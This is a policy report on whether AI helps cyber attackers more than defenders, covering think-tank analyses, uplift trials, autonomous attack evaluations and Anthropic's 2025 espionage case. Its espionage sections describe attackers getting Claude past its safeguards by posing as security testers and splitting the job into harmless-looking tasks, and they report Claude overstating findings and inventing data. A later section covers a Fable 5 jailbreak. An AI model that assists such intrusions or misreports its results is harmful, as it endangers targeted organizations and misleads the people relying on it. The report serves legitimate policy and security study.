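# National security think tanks on whether AI cyber offense warrants controls on frontier AI

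## Whether AI helps cyber attackers more than defenders

Advanced AI models can find software flaws, write code that exploits them and help engineers fix them. Since 2025, think tanks that advise the US government have studied whether these abilities favor attackers or defenders, and whether the answer justifies controls on frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Limits on chips, users or developers could give defenders more time if attackers gain more from AI, but if defenders gain more, the limits could do harm by keeping useful tools from the hospitals, utilities and software companies that need protection.

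Six institutions recur in this debate. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, studies how new technologies affect security. RAND, a nonprofit research institution with long ties to the US military, runs experiments and analyzes policy. In RAND's *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) urged governments to settle how they will make decisions before the precise capabilities of AI-enabled attacks are known. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) is a Washington think tank on defense policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also in Washington, has looked at the economic side, and its *Who Pays?* includes a call for businesses to build security into software before release, now that AI empowers attackers. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organization in New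 York, publishes analysis of US foreign policy. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a smaller organization that works only on AI.

Most of these researchers frame the question in terms of the offense–defense balance, the relative advantage of attacking over defending, often expressed as the ratio of resources each side needs to succeed. The concept comes from international relations, where Robert Jervis used it in 1978 to explain when states are likely to fight. By an old rule of thumb for land war, an invader needs three times the defender's force. Many analysts believe that cyberspace favors the attacker instead, although analysts have never reached a consensus, as Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. The researchers also often refer to the kill chain, which is the sequence of stages in a cyberattack, from scouting a target to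 achieving the attacker's aim, and to uplift, which is the improvement in a person's performance that comes from having AI.

Outside funders paid for the main studies. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that has long supported research on AI risks, funded the CNAS report. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology funded the CSET analysis. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, commissioned RAND's trial.

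### Lohn's inventory of arguments

Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, asked how AI would shift the balance between cyber attackers and defenders, without trying to settle whether cyberspace favors attackers today. He searched the literature and found nine arguments that defenders have the advantage, such as that attacks take time, and nine that attackers do, such as that they need only one success. He added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Jervis and Divyam Nandrajog had collected. He then considered whether AI might strengthen, weaken or leave each one unchanged, and how.

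The answer often depends on how far AI advances, so Lohn defined four levels. At the "status quo" level, AI speeds up skilled people but makes too many errors to work alone. "Reliable and independent" AI can carry out well-documented tasks without supervision. "Expert" AI can choose its own course of action and handle rare problems that call for creativity. At the level of "hard limits," AI surpasses every human expert and only mathematics and physics constrain it, so it still cannot guess a random password faster than the available computing power allows. The answer also depends on access, since a capability that a few companies control has different effects from one that anybody can download.

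How much AI could help defenders with patching depends on how capable it is. Many organizations install updates late because they have too few staff to work through a long list of fixes, which reliable AI could do. Others delay because an update might break something else on their network, and judging that risk may take expert-level AI.

Lohn ended up with 44 possible effects, which he sorted into five categories. Most categories contain effects that point in opposite directions.

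| Lohn's category | An effect that could help defenders | An effect that could help attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the digital ecosystem | Devices that run AI locally need fewer network connections | Faster coding produces more software to protect |
| Hardening digital environments | AI applies standard safeguards that small organizations lack the staff to apply | AI uncovers flaws that are hard to patch, such as those in hardware |
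| Tactical aspects of digital engagements | Defenders can run larger models on their own machines | Attack software can act alone inside networks that have no outside connection |
| Incentives and opportunities | AI connects scattered clues about who carried out an attack | People with little training gain access to advanced techniques |
| Strategic effects on conflict and crisis | Owners harden or disconnect high-risk systems | Attackers prepare fast enough to support an invasion |

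AI could enlarge the advantage defenders already have in computing power. Defenders can install as much of it as they can afford, while an intruder has to use the victim's machines or exchange data with a remote server, and both risk detection. For example, a defender can scan a gigabyte of software for flaws, but an intruder would risk detection by scanning it in place or copying it out. The advantage does not apply to work that attackers do on their own machines, such as searching open-source code.

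The stages of an attack often depend on one another, and long preparation gives defenders some warning. Lohn argues that AI could erode this protection even if it sped up defenders more than attackers, because an intrusion that takes days instead of months could be used in a short war. But he adds that if any one stage stays slow, the whole campaign stays slow.

Lohn uses a thought experiment to examine the claim that attackers need only one success. Suppose a superior defensive AI identifies and blocks a million techniques, and an inferior offensive AI identifies only a thousand. The attacker still gets in if even one of the thousand is missing from the defender's million. With invented numbers, suppose each of the attacker's techniques independently has a 99.9 percent chance of being on the defender's list. The chance that the list covers all thousand is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or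 about 37 percent, so the weaker attacker succeeds about 63 percent of the time. This result assumes that the two systems search independently. Lohn also considers the case where the better system finds everything the worse one finds and more, which leaves the attacker nothing to try. Nobody yet knows which assumption better describes AI models, many of which learn from similar data.

Lohn declines to say whether these effects favor attackers or defenders overall. "Advantage" can mean lower cost, greater destruction, more coercive power or more stolen information, and AI may push these in different directions. Gains will also differ among attackers, such as thrill seekers, ransomware gangs and intelligence agencies, and among defenders, such as banks and small water utilities. He thinks an overall verdict would be of little use to policymakers, who should want to push the balance toward defense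 wherever it stands. He describes his assessments as preliminary. CSET comes closest to a forecast in its summary of the analysis, which says defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably performs the tasks that now overwhelm them and if they keep up with the faster discovery of flaws.

### Withers's three routes to an attacker advantage

In *Tipping the Scales* (CNAS, September 2025), Caleb Withers accepts that attackers have long had a structural advantage because defenders must secure every part of a large network, but he thinks AI has so far reduced that advantage. Machine learning filters spam, recognizes malicious software and monitors more network traffic than any human team could. Once someone has written such a tool, running it on another thousand computers costs little, which helps defenders because they have more computers to protect. Withers identifies three things that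 could reverse this trend: rising inference costs, automation of the whole kill chain, and unreliability that attackers tolerate better than defenders.

Withers devotes more space to the attacker's case than to the defender's, "not necessarily because the evidence for it is stronger," but because a shift toward attackers would be so destabilizing. The report is therefore better read as an analysis of a risk than as a prediction. In December 2025, he told the legal scholar Kevin Frazier on the podcast *Caleb Withers on the Cybersecurity Frontier in the Age of AI* that most of the arguments for a net benefit to defenders still apply to frontier models.

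Withers observes that the best results increasingly come from running large models for a long time, which takes a lot of inference compute (the computing power used to run a trained model rather than to train it). If so, a defender's costs grow with the number of systems to check, while an attacker can spend heavily on a few.

A hypothetical hospital group has 5,000 systems and $1 million a year to check them. A conventional scanner costs $1 per system, so a full check costs $5,000. A thorough review by a frontier model costs $2,000 per system, or $10 million for all of them, so the group can afford to review only 500, a tenth of the total. An attacker who picks five systems pays $10,000 for the same quality of review and is almost certain to include at least one that the group has not reviewed. The attacker always had a thousand times fewer systems to examine, but with the conventional scanner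 the group could afford to check all of its own.

Falling prices weaken this argument. By Withers's own account, the price of a given level of capability has dropped at least tenfold a year since 2020. After a year at that rate, the review in the example costs $200, and the hospital group can cover all 5,000 systems within its budget. But developers keep launching their newest models at high prices. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, published that year, puts the model's running cost at roughly five times that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two months earlier. An attacker with the newest model may find flaws that a defender's review with last year's model missed.

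The argument therefore depends on whether important flaws run out. Withers doubts they will, because complex software contains an effectively inexhaustible supply. Lohn thinks defenders using AI at scale might find and fix most of them, or write more software whose security they can prove mathematically. The example also overstates the defender's burden, because many of the 5,000 systems would run the same programs. One review of a shared program protects every computer whose owner installs the fix.

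Measurements from the UK support the premise that extra spending buys better attacks. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, performance rose with the logarithm of inference compute, so each tenfold increase in spending brought a roughly equal gain, and researchers saw no plateau. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models process) improved results by up to 59 percent. The same relationship limits how much an attacker gains by concentrating spending on fewer systems, since spending a thousand times more per system brings only three of those equal gains. For defenders, AISI reports that a frontier model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens. At that price, searching each of the 5,000 invented systems once would cost under £750,000. In his conversation with Frazier, Withers conceded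 that running costs were not yet a big deal for defenders.

Individual actions in a cyberattack take seconds, but a sophisticated operation can take months of planning and thousands of hours of labor. Withers suggests this helps explain why cyberattacks played only a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI system that carried out every stage without human help would remove the delay. Governments could then prepare attacks on short notice to accompany military action, and exchanges of cyberattacks could escalate faster than diplomats could respond.

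Autonomy would also deprive defenders of one way to detect and stop intrusions. Human operators usually direct an intrusion over a communication link, which defenders can detect or seize control of, as they did after Russian hackers compromised the SolarWinds company's software. An AI agent that needed no instructions could avoid using such a link. However, Lohn's point about computing power weighs against this scenario, because a capable agent may be too large to hide on the victim's machines. Autonomy also affects what governments can use intrusions for more than it affects who wins a given intrusion. Defenders could automate just as fully and still lose the warning time that slow attacks gave them.

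AI models that solve hard coding problems also make elementary mistakes, which can hurt defenders more than attackers. An attacker can usually try again when a tool fails, but a defender whose tool wrongly shuts down a server has disrupted its own organization. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike showed in July 2024 how far such damage can spread. Attackers might also trick an automated defense into locking out legitimate users. Withers adds that developers struggle to measure what their models can do and to restrain the models once they know. For example, Google researchers improved models' performance on a test of finding vulnerabilities by a factor of 20 by giving them ordinary coding tools and letting them correct their own mistakes.

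Lohn notes, however, that a failed attempt can reveal attackers' intentions, infrastructure and techniques. This part of Withers's case should also weaken as models become more reliable, but his argument about cost could still hold however much the technology improves.

### RAND's trial and its retest

In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) measured how AI affects the ability of people below expert level to carry out attacks, which neither Lohn nor Withers did. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the RAND team gave 157 participants practice attacks and randomly assigned half of them access to AI tools, with models including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tasks formed three attack chains, each of which a participant had to follow from beginning to end.

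The uplift was mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Small groups can easily produce an 18-point difference by chance. If, for illustration, the trial had 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and about 30 percent completed the chain, the standard error of the difference would be about 10 points. Statisticians usually look for a gap of about two standard errors, which here would be 20 points. The trial therefore does not rule out uplift, but any effect was too small for a study of this size to detect reliably.

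Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. The RAND team interprets this as help with getting started, with AI supplying some basic skills or the motivation to continue. But according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 1,078 teams in a hacking contest and found that AI helped experienced teams and did less for weaker ones. Comparing contest entrants is less rigorous than comparing randomized groups, as RAND did, but the result is a reason for caution about claims that AI mainly helps beginners.

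Refusals also slowed participants down. Half of those with AI saw a model decline a request, and 40 percent of that half needed three or more follow-ups. It is less clear whether the safeguards stopped anyone who would otherwise have succeeded, because so few people in either group completed the harder chains.

RAND published a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, less than a month after the trial. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program in which an AI model runs commands, reads the results and continues by itself. Using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process hung. The human participants in the trial had worked for up to eight hours with the chatbots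 of August 2025.

The retest did not measure uplift, because it had no human participants and no control group. It also replaced both older models with newer ones and conversation with autonomous action, so it cannot show which change mattered more. Still, it strongly suggests that a novice who could not finish these attacks with a chatbot's advice can now hand them to an agent. The researchers also saw one model continue from where a different model had stopped, which saved time and money. Real attackers may be able to exploit a partly repaired system in the same way.

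### What changes when someone defends the network

RAND's challenges were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the attacker breaks into a practice system that nobody is monitoring. Such tests show that a model can exploit a known kind of weakness, but not whether a security team would have noticed the intrusion, stopped it or repaired the weakness beforehand with AI of its own. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend tests with active defenders, even though these cost more and their results depend on the defenders' skill.

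In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested an AI attacker on practice networks, first without a defender and then against an AI defender that could tighten settings, watch for intruders and respond. The best defensive strategy cut the attacker's success rate from 100 percent to zero on two networks, one with 6 machines and the other with 30. In a scenario modeled on military intelligence, the attacker compromised all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. On a corporate network, the defender slowed the attack by a factor of three and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45 percent.

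Results depended heavily on the quality of the defender. A smaller model detected the corporate intrusion ten times faster than the frontier model did, but it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out. It lost 11 of 13 machines, the same number as with no defender. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a company that develops security AI. One of their strategies also gave the defender full control of every machine, which few real security teams have. Real defenders must also keep services running. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) scored AI defenders on availability as well as on blocking intrusions, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarize the outcome as no statistically significant difference between attack and defense. These experiments suggest that tests on undefended networks exaggerate the attacker's advantage, by an amount that varies widely between networks.

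### Which judgments from 2025 no longer hold

Several of Withers's statements about current capabilities are out of date. In September 2025 he wrote that an "autonomous hacker" that could execute an entire attack was speculative, and that AI agents tended to lose focus on long tasks. AISI has since tested models on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network, which it estimates would take a human expert 14 hours. With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. The best single run in that study, with a higher limit, reached step 22. IAPS reports that Mythos Preview later completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly protected company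 networks on its own. Neither model completed a second simulation, which involved an industrial control system.

Withers also wrote that the practical effects of frontier AI were largely incremental and that it had discovered a small but growing number of flaws. Two months later, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that relied heavily on its Claude model. By April 2026, IAPS could cite more than 500 vulnerabilities found by Opus 4.6 and, according to Anthropic, thousands of serious ones found by Mythos. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working exploit had fallen from 23 days in 2025 to 20 hours. This drop affects the balance between attackers and defenders because organizations that install updates once a quarter were already too slow at 23 days.

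Given these results, automation of the whole kill chain looks closer than Withers assumed. But they do not show that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because the same models also find flaws for defenders to fix. IAPS distinguishes current models from what it calls highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which would plan and run operations for weeks or months with little or no human intervention. It expects that such agents could emerge by the end of the decade if current trends hold. Governments could then launch operations on demand, and criminal groups would probably acquire the same capability as costs fell.

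## How think tanks read the 2025 AI espionage report

Most evidence about AI and hacking comes from tests, but in November 2025 policy researchers got a detailed account of a real case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on November 13, reported that a group the company linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code against roughly 30 organizations. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It detected the activity in mid-September and spent ten days tracing it, closing accounts and notifying affected organizations.

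The group built a software framework that broke each intrusion into small tasks and handed them to copies of Claude, which used ordinary open-source security tools. People chose the targets and approved the move from scouting to breaking in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

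Anthropic admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The company called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It could see only how Claude was used, so its view that the case probably reflects how other frontier models behave is conjecture. A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the peak speed in its public summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often multiple per second.

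Errors persisted in the commentary. CFR's *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, published the following week, still says the hackers carried out thousands of actions per second. The American Security Project, another US think tank, said a human stepped in only once during attacks on networks in thirty countries. Anthropic had reported attacks on about thirty organizations, with several human decisions in each campaign.

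### What outsiders could check

Anthropic's report contains no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that security agencies often publish so that other organizations can search their own systems for the same intruder. According to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, defenders therefore could not tell whether the campaign had reached them too. Anthropic's threat intelligence head, Jacob Klein, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs. Some specialists may have been able to check parts of the account, though the public could not.

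The link to China also rests largely on Anthropic's word. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese groups, targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and operators who kept office hours and took weekends off. He said he could not disclose all the evidence. China's foreign ministry replied that the company had made accusations without evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

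Commentators concluded from the report that autonomous attacks had arrived, that AI had given the attackers abilities they would otherwise have lacked, that Anthropic's safeguards had failed (or, according to some, had worked), and that governments needed new policies.

### How autonomous the attacks were

The report gives good reason to think AI worked at every stage of the kill chain. Columbia University researcher Jason Healey said in Breaking Defense's *Chinese use of Claude AI for hacking will drive demand for AI* (2025) that earlier stories about AI in hacking had involved only one or a few stages. The requests also came too fast for a person to have typed each command. But ordinary scripts can work just as fast, so the speed doesn't show how much judgment the AI exercised.

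The 80 to 90 percent figure is harder to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of activity, and published no calculation. AI's share of the activity can differ greatly from its share of the skill involved. If an intrusion takes 100 steps and AI performs 85 of them, all routine scans and password checks, it has done 85 percent of the activity, even if the attack would have failed without the 15 steps people performed. The figure also covers only tactical operations, so it leaves out building the framework, which Klein called the hardest part of the system and "human intensive."

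Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reported that several academics doubted the figure. Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen thought the case was closer to advanced automation than to true autonomy, and said that existing scripts could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University thought many details were plausible but probably overstated. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote that outsiders still did not know how often people had intervened or which tasks AI had accelerated. Klein himself told CyberScoop that the operation was not fully automatic. On the published evidence, people directed the campaign and AI carried out most of the steps. That is less autonomy than IAPS expects of agents that would plan and run operations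 for months.

### What the attackers gained

Anthropic's evidence suggests that AI let each person do more work, but it shows little sign of new skills. The group relied overwhelmingly on standard tools, and the code it wrote mainly connected them. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people. By the company's estimate, people did 10 to 20 percent of the work in each campaign, so the same staff could run five to ten times as many campaigns. Klein's figure fits the upper end of that range. The range excludes the labor of building the framework, but the group could reuse the framework against later targets.

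Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off the shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. Tom Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, answered that the innovation was the framework, and that the campaign looked like a research project on using AI for espionage. Uren, a former analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), writes the cybersecurity newsletter Seriously Risky Business, which the legal and security journal Lawfare republishes. Both points can be true, because a well-run security team might catch each technique, while automation lets the attacker try many more organizations, including those without such a team.

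Joshua Wallin, a fellow at CNAS, told Breaking Defense that speed and automation seemed valuable even to a highly capable group. He said such a group could also keep its best custom tools secret by using public ones. Healey expected China's weaker teams to gain the most. They could use fewer resources to attack smaller defense contractors, leaving elite teams free for the hardest targets.

The campaign is not enough to establish whether AI let anyone do what they could not do before. RAND's trial compared people with and without AI, but nobody knows what these hackers would have achieved without Claude. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, told Congress the hackers were sophisticated and well resourced, according to MeriTalk, so Anthropic's statement that less experienced groups can now potentially mount such attacks is a forecast.

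### How the safeguards performed

The attackers got past Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and dividing the job so that each request looked harmless. Jason Van der Schyff, an ASPI fellow, argued in The Strategist's *AI-enabled intrusions* (2025) that guardrails work only if the model has the full context. A state could prevent that by opening thousands of fresh sessions. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the sustained activity, and the company cut the group off, but only after some intrusions had succeeded.

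No one knows how well such monitoring works in general. Anthropic gave no start date for the campaign, so outsiders cannot calculate how long detection took, and detecting one group does not show how many others escaped notice. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers may have wanted Anthropic to see them. She reasoned that a Chinese state group that valued secrecy would probably have built its own system, so the operation may have been a message to Washington. If she is right, the detection is weak evidence that monitoring catches attackers who try to hide. Uren's idea of a research project would explain why the hackers chose Claude even if they did not want publicity.

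### What the think tanks concluded

Anthropic itself recommended better safeguards, more sharing of threat information and wider use of AI by defenders, and it sells products for that last purpose. Policy writers responded in different ways. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* is an institutional memo without named authors. Teddy Nemeroff wrote *The era of AI-orchestrated hacking has begun* for Just Security, an online journal of law and national security. Janet Egan and Michelle Nie wrote *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts With Knowing They're Happening* (2026) for Lawfare. Egan is deputy director of the technology program at CNAS, where Nie was a visiting fellow.

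| Source | Main inference | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | AI agents have opened a new era in cyberattacks, although people supervised this one | A warning that democracies are unprepared, with no specific measure |
| Uren | Automated hacking suits states that tolerate mistakes, such as China and North Korea | None |
| IAPS | States can attack more targets at once, and weaker groups will follow | Realistic tests of models, basic security for infrastructure, early access for defenders |
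| Nemeroff | Any resourceful adversary could run a similar campaign | AI defenses for poorly protected organizations and stronger safeguards on models |
| Egan and Nie | The US government cannot systematically tell which attacks depend on AI | An investigative board and lasting legal protection for companies that share information |

CFR goes furthest in claiming that the advantage moved toward attackers in 2025, but its two statistics do not establish this because neither compares what attackers and defenders gained. One, from an IBM survey, concerns companies that lacked controls on access to AI. The other is a European estimate that AI-supported phishing made up more than 80 percent of observed social engineering (deceiving people into giving access or information).

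Uren's inference is narrower and follows more directly from the reported errors. A group that steals trade secrets from many companies can tolerate an AI agent that botches some attempts. An intelligence agency targeting one head of state has no one else to target if the AI agent exposes the operation, so Uren expects Western agencies to gain less from automation.

CSET's Lohn and IAPS differ on whether existing defenses still work. According to CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025), a summary of his December op-ed in the National Interest, Lohn sees the deeper threat as the breakdown of defense in depth against adaptive, large-scale attackers. Defense in depth places several barriers in an intruder's path so that the failure of one does not let the intruder in. If three barriers each independently stop nine attempts in ten, one attempt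 in a thousand gets through all three. An attacker who makes 50 attempts then has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding at least once, while one who makes 2,000 has about an 86 percent chance. Real defenders might notice failed attempts and respond, but an attacker might also learn from them.

IAPS argues that automated attacks exploit existing gaps, such as default passwords and missing updates, and do not make robust security obsolete. Only a small number of intrusions were confirmed among some 30 targets, which fits this view better. But IAPS also calls the targets well defended, which is hard to reconcile with its argument about basic gaps. Anthropic called some targets high-value but did not describe their defenses, so its report cannot settle the disagreement.

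RAND and CSIS appear to have published no direct response. Neither they nor CSET had a witness at the joint hearing two House subcommittees held on December 17, 2025. Members focused on Anthropic's report, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. The House Homeland Security Committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2025) lists the witnesses as Graham and executives from Google, Quantum Xchange and Seven Hill Ventures. Lohn testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in April 2026 about China's pursuit of US data, including earlier hacking campaigns, according to CSET (2026).

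### The CNAS case for investigating AI attacks

Egan and Nie first point out that Anthropic could see the campaign because it took place on the company's own platform, where a team watches for abuse. A government investigator with only a breached network to examine may not know whether AI was involved. They compare this with Australia's first online census, which crashed within hours in 2016. People speculated about foreign espionage, and investigators needed months to establish that an amateur attack had brought down a poorly prepared system.

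They propose an AI Security Review Board modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and company representatives that the US government set up in 2022. That panel investigated how Chinese hackers entered government email accounts through Microsoft's cloud in 2023, and blamed avoidable errors by the company. Microsoft then said it was working on all 16 of the panel's recommendations. But the panel had part-time members and no power to compel evidence, and the Trump administration dissolved it in early 2025. The new board would have full-time experts, its own funding and subpoena power, and would publish its findings.

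Egan and Nie distinguish the board's work from the notices that the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 requires within 72 hours. Those notices help the government respond to an incident, while the board would establish its causes. They also want Congress to pass a long-term renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share threat information. When they wrote, Congress had extended it only until September 2026.

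A board with subpoena power could have demanded the details Easterly found missing, such as prompts, failures and how often humans intervened. It would have less to demand if the attackers ran an open-weight model, whose published parameters let anyone with suitable hardware run and alter it, because no AI company would hold a record of their requests. Egan and Nie think open models make the board even more necessary, because it could spot new capabilities in real attacks. But its investigators would have to infer the use of AI from traces on the victims' systems. In a later IAPS paper on this problem, *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, Kraprayoon, Staes-Polet and colleagues argue that defenders must first become able to detect such agents.

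### From the incident to controls

None of the five readings uses the hackers' actions to support chip export controls. The hackers used an American company's hosted model, so they needed no advanced chips of their own to run it. The case is more relevant to monitoring and customer checks, because the hackers got Claude's help by posing as security testers. A developer could verify a customer's identity and employer before allowing security testing. An intelligence service could still set up a front company or take over a genuine customer's account, so checks would make access harder but would not prevent it.

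Restrictions on hosted models could also push attackers toward models that developers can't monitor. Nemeroff argues that Anthropic discovered and stopped the group only because the group used a proprietary model, and that attackers will turn to open models as these improve. Egan and Nie note that Chinese open-weight models trail the frontier by only months and that skilled users can remove their guardrails. They cite tests by the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in which a DeepSeek model was 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. However, a model that follows such instructions may still be bad at hacking.

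Nemeroff remarks in passing that selling China more powerful chips will help it produce more unsafe models, faster. This may be a reason to limit sales, but that reason depends on a prediction about Chinese developers. Limiting future chip sales also cannot take back models that anyone can already download.

It is unclear how much attackers would lose by switching models. The framework consisted mostly of commercial or open-source components, which suggests that its builders could connect it to another model. Yet they chose Claude despite the risk of exposure. If they chose it because it performed better, denying them access would have hindered them, but if they wanted publicity or an experiment, the choice is weak evidence of how much they needed it. A restriction is most useful while hosted models are far better than open ones. As that gap narrows, the loss of visibility into attackers'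 activity matters more.

Later evidence is mixed. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in July, in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, that most AI systems, not only frontier models, can now carry out cyberattacks automatically. This strengthens the case that attackers can switch away from hosted models. But a catalog entry for another Anthropic misuse report, issued in September 2026, lists 37 numbered groups, which suggests that many had not switched. The most capable groups may still have left, since Anthropic can count only those it detects.

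CFR's tone hardened after Anthropic released Mythos Preview. In November 2025, CFR had stressed that people supervised the attack. Its *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, from April 2026, describes a model that can combine several weaknesses to take full control of a system. The change in tone reflects a more capable model, not new evidence about the 2025 campaign. Uren, Nemeroff, Egan and Nie do not appear to have publicly revised their readings of that campaign.

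## Export controls, access restrictions and duties on developers

The US government can try to limit AI-enabled hacking by controlling who gets advanced chips, restricting who may use a finished model, or requiring developers to test, secure and report on their models. Chip controls work slowly, by making a rival's whole AI industry more expensive to run. An access restriction can take effect within hours, as one did in June 2026, but it achieves little if other models can do the same things. Duties on developers mainly give the government information, and they can cover models a company has built but not released.

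### Chip export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, limits China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Withers supports these controls because China's budget is limited, so if computing power costs Chinese developers more, they can afford fewer of the huge training runs that produce frontier models. They can also afford to run fewer copies of a finished model, which matters more as the best results come to depend on inference compute. He therefore rejects the claim that DeepSeek's R1, a strong and efficient Chinese model, proved the controls pointless.

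Withers concedes that enforcement is weak. Smuggling is widespread, and the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and SMIC have sometimes obtained advanced manufacturing equipment despite the rules. A single shipment of high-end chips can be worth more than BIS's enforcement budget. He wants Congress to fund BIS well enough to look for violations instead of reacting to them.

Better enforcement can't stop efficiency gains, however. Suppose the controls double what a Chinese hacking unit pays for computing power, so a fixed budget runs half as many AI agents. If prices keep falling at the tenfold yearly rate Withers reports, they halve in less than four months, and the unit can then run as many agents as before. This example somewhat overstates the problem, because part of the price drop comes from better chips, which the controls withhold. American developers also benefit from falling prices, so the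 controls can still keep China behind the United States. But they are less able to keep Chinese hackers below a fixed level of skill, such as the level needed to break into a hospital with unpatched software.

Support for chip controls extends beyond CNAS. Griswold, Hammond and Chartan, who work at the conservative groups American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, urged Congress to use its defense bill for fiscal year 2027 to strengthen the controls. They warned that the existing system "may prove entirely inadequate" against China's efforts to undermine it.

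### The June 2026 directive

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity program. A week earlier, President Trump had issued an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on releasing frontier models.

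On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to deny both models to every foreign national, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

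Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic described the findings as minor and said GPT-5.5 could produce them too.

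Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities. It also reports that every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings, but if they are right, the directive denied foreign attackers almost nothing that the Amazon researchers had demonstrated.

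The government may also have acted out of concern that a Chinese-linked group might gain access to Mythos. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions anonymously sourced reports of this concern, which nobody has confirmed publicly.

On June 26, Commerce again allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. The same day, another developer released its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government thus obtained a similar restriction without an export order.

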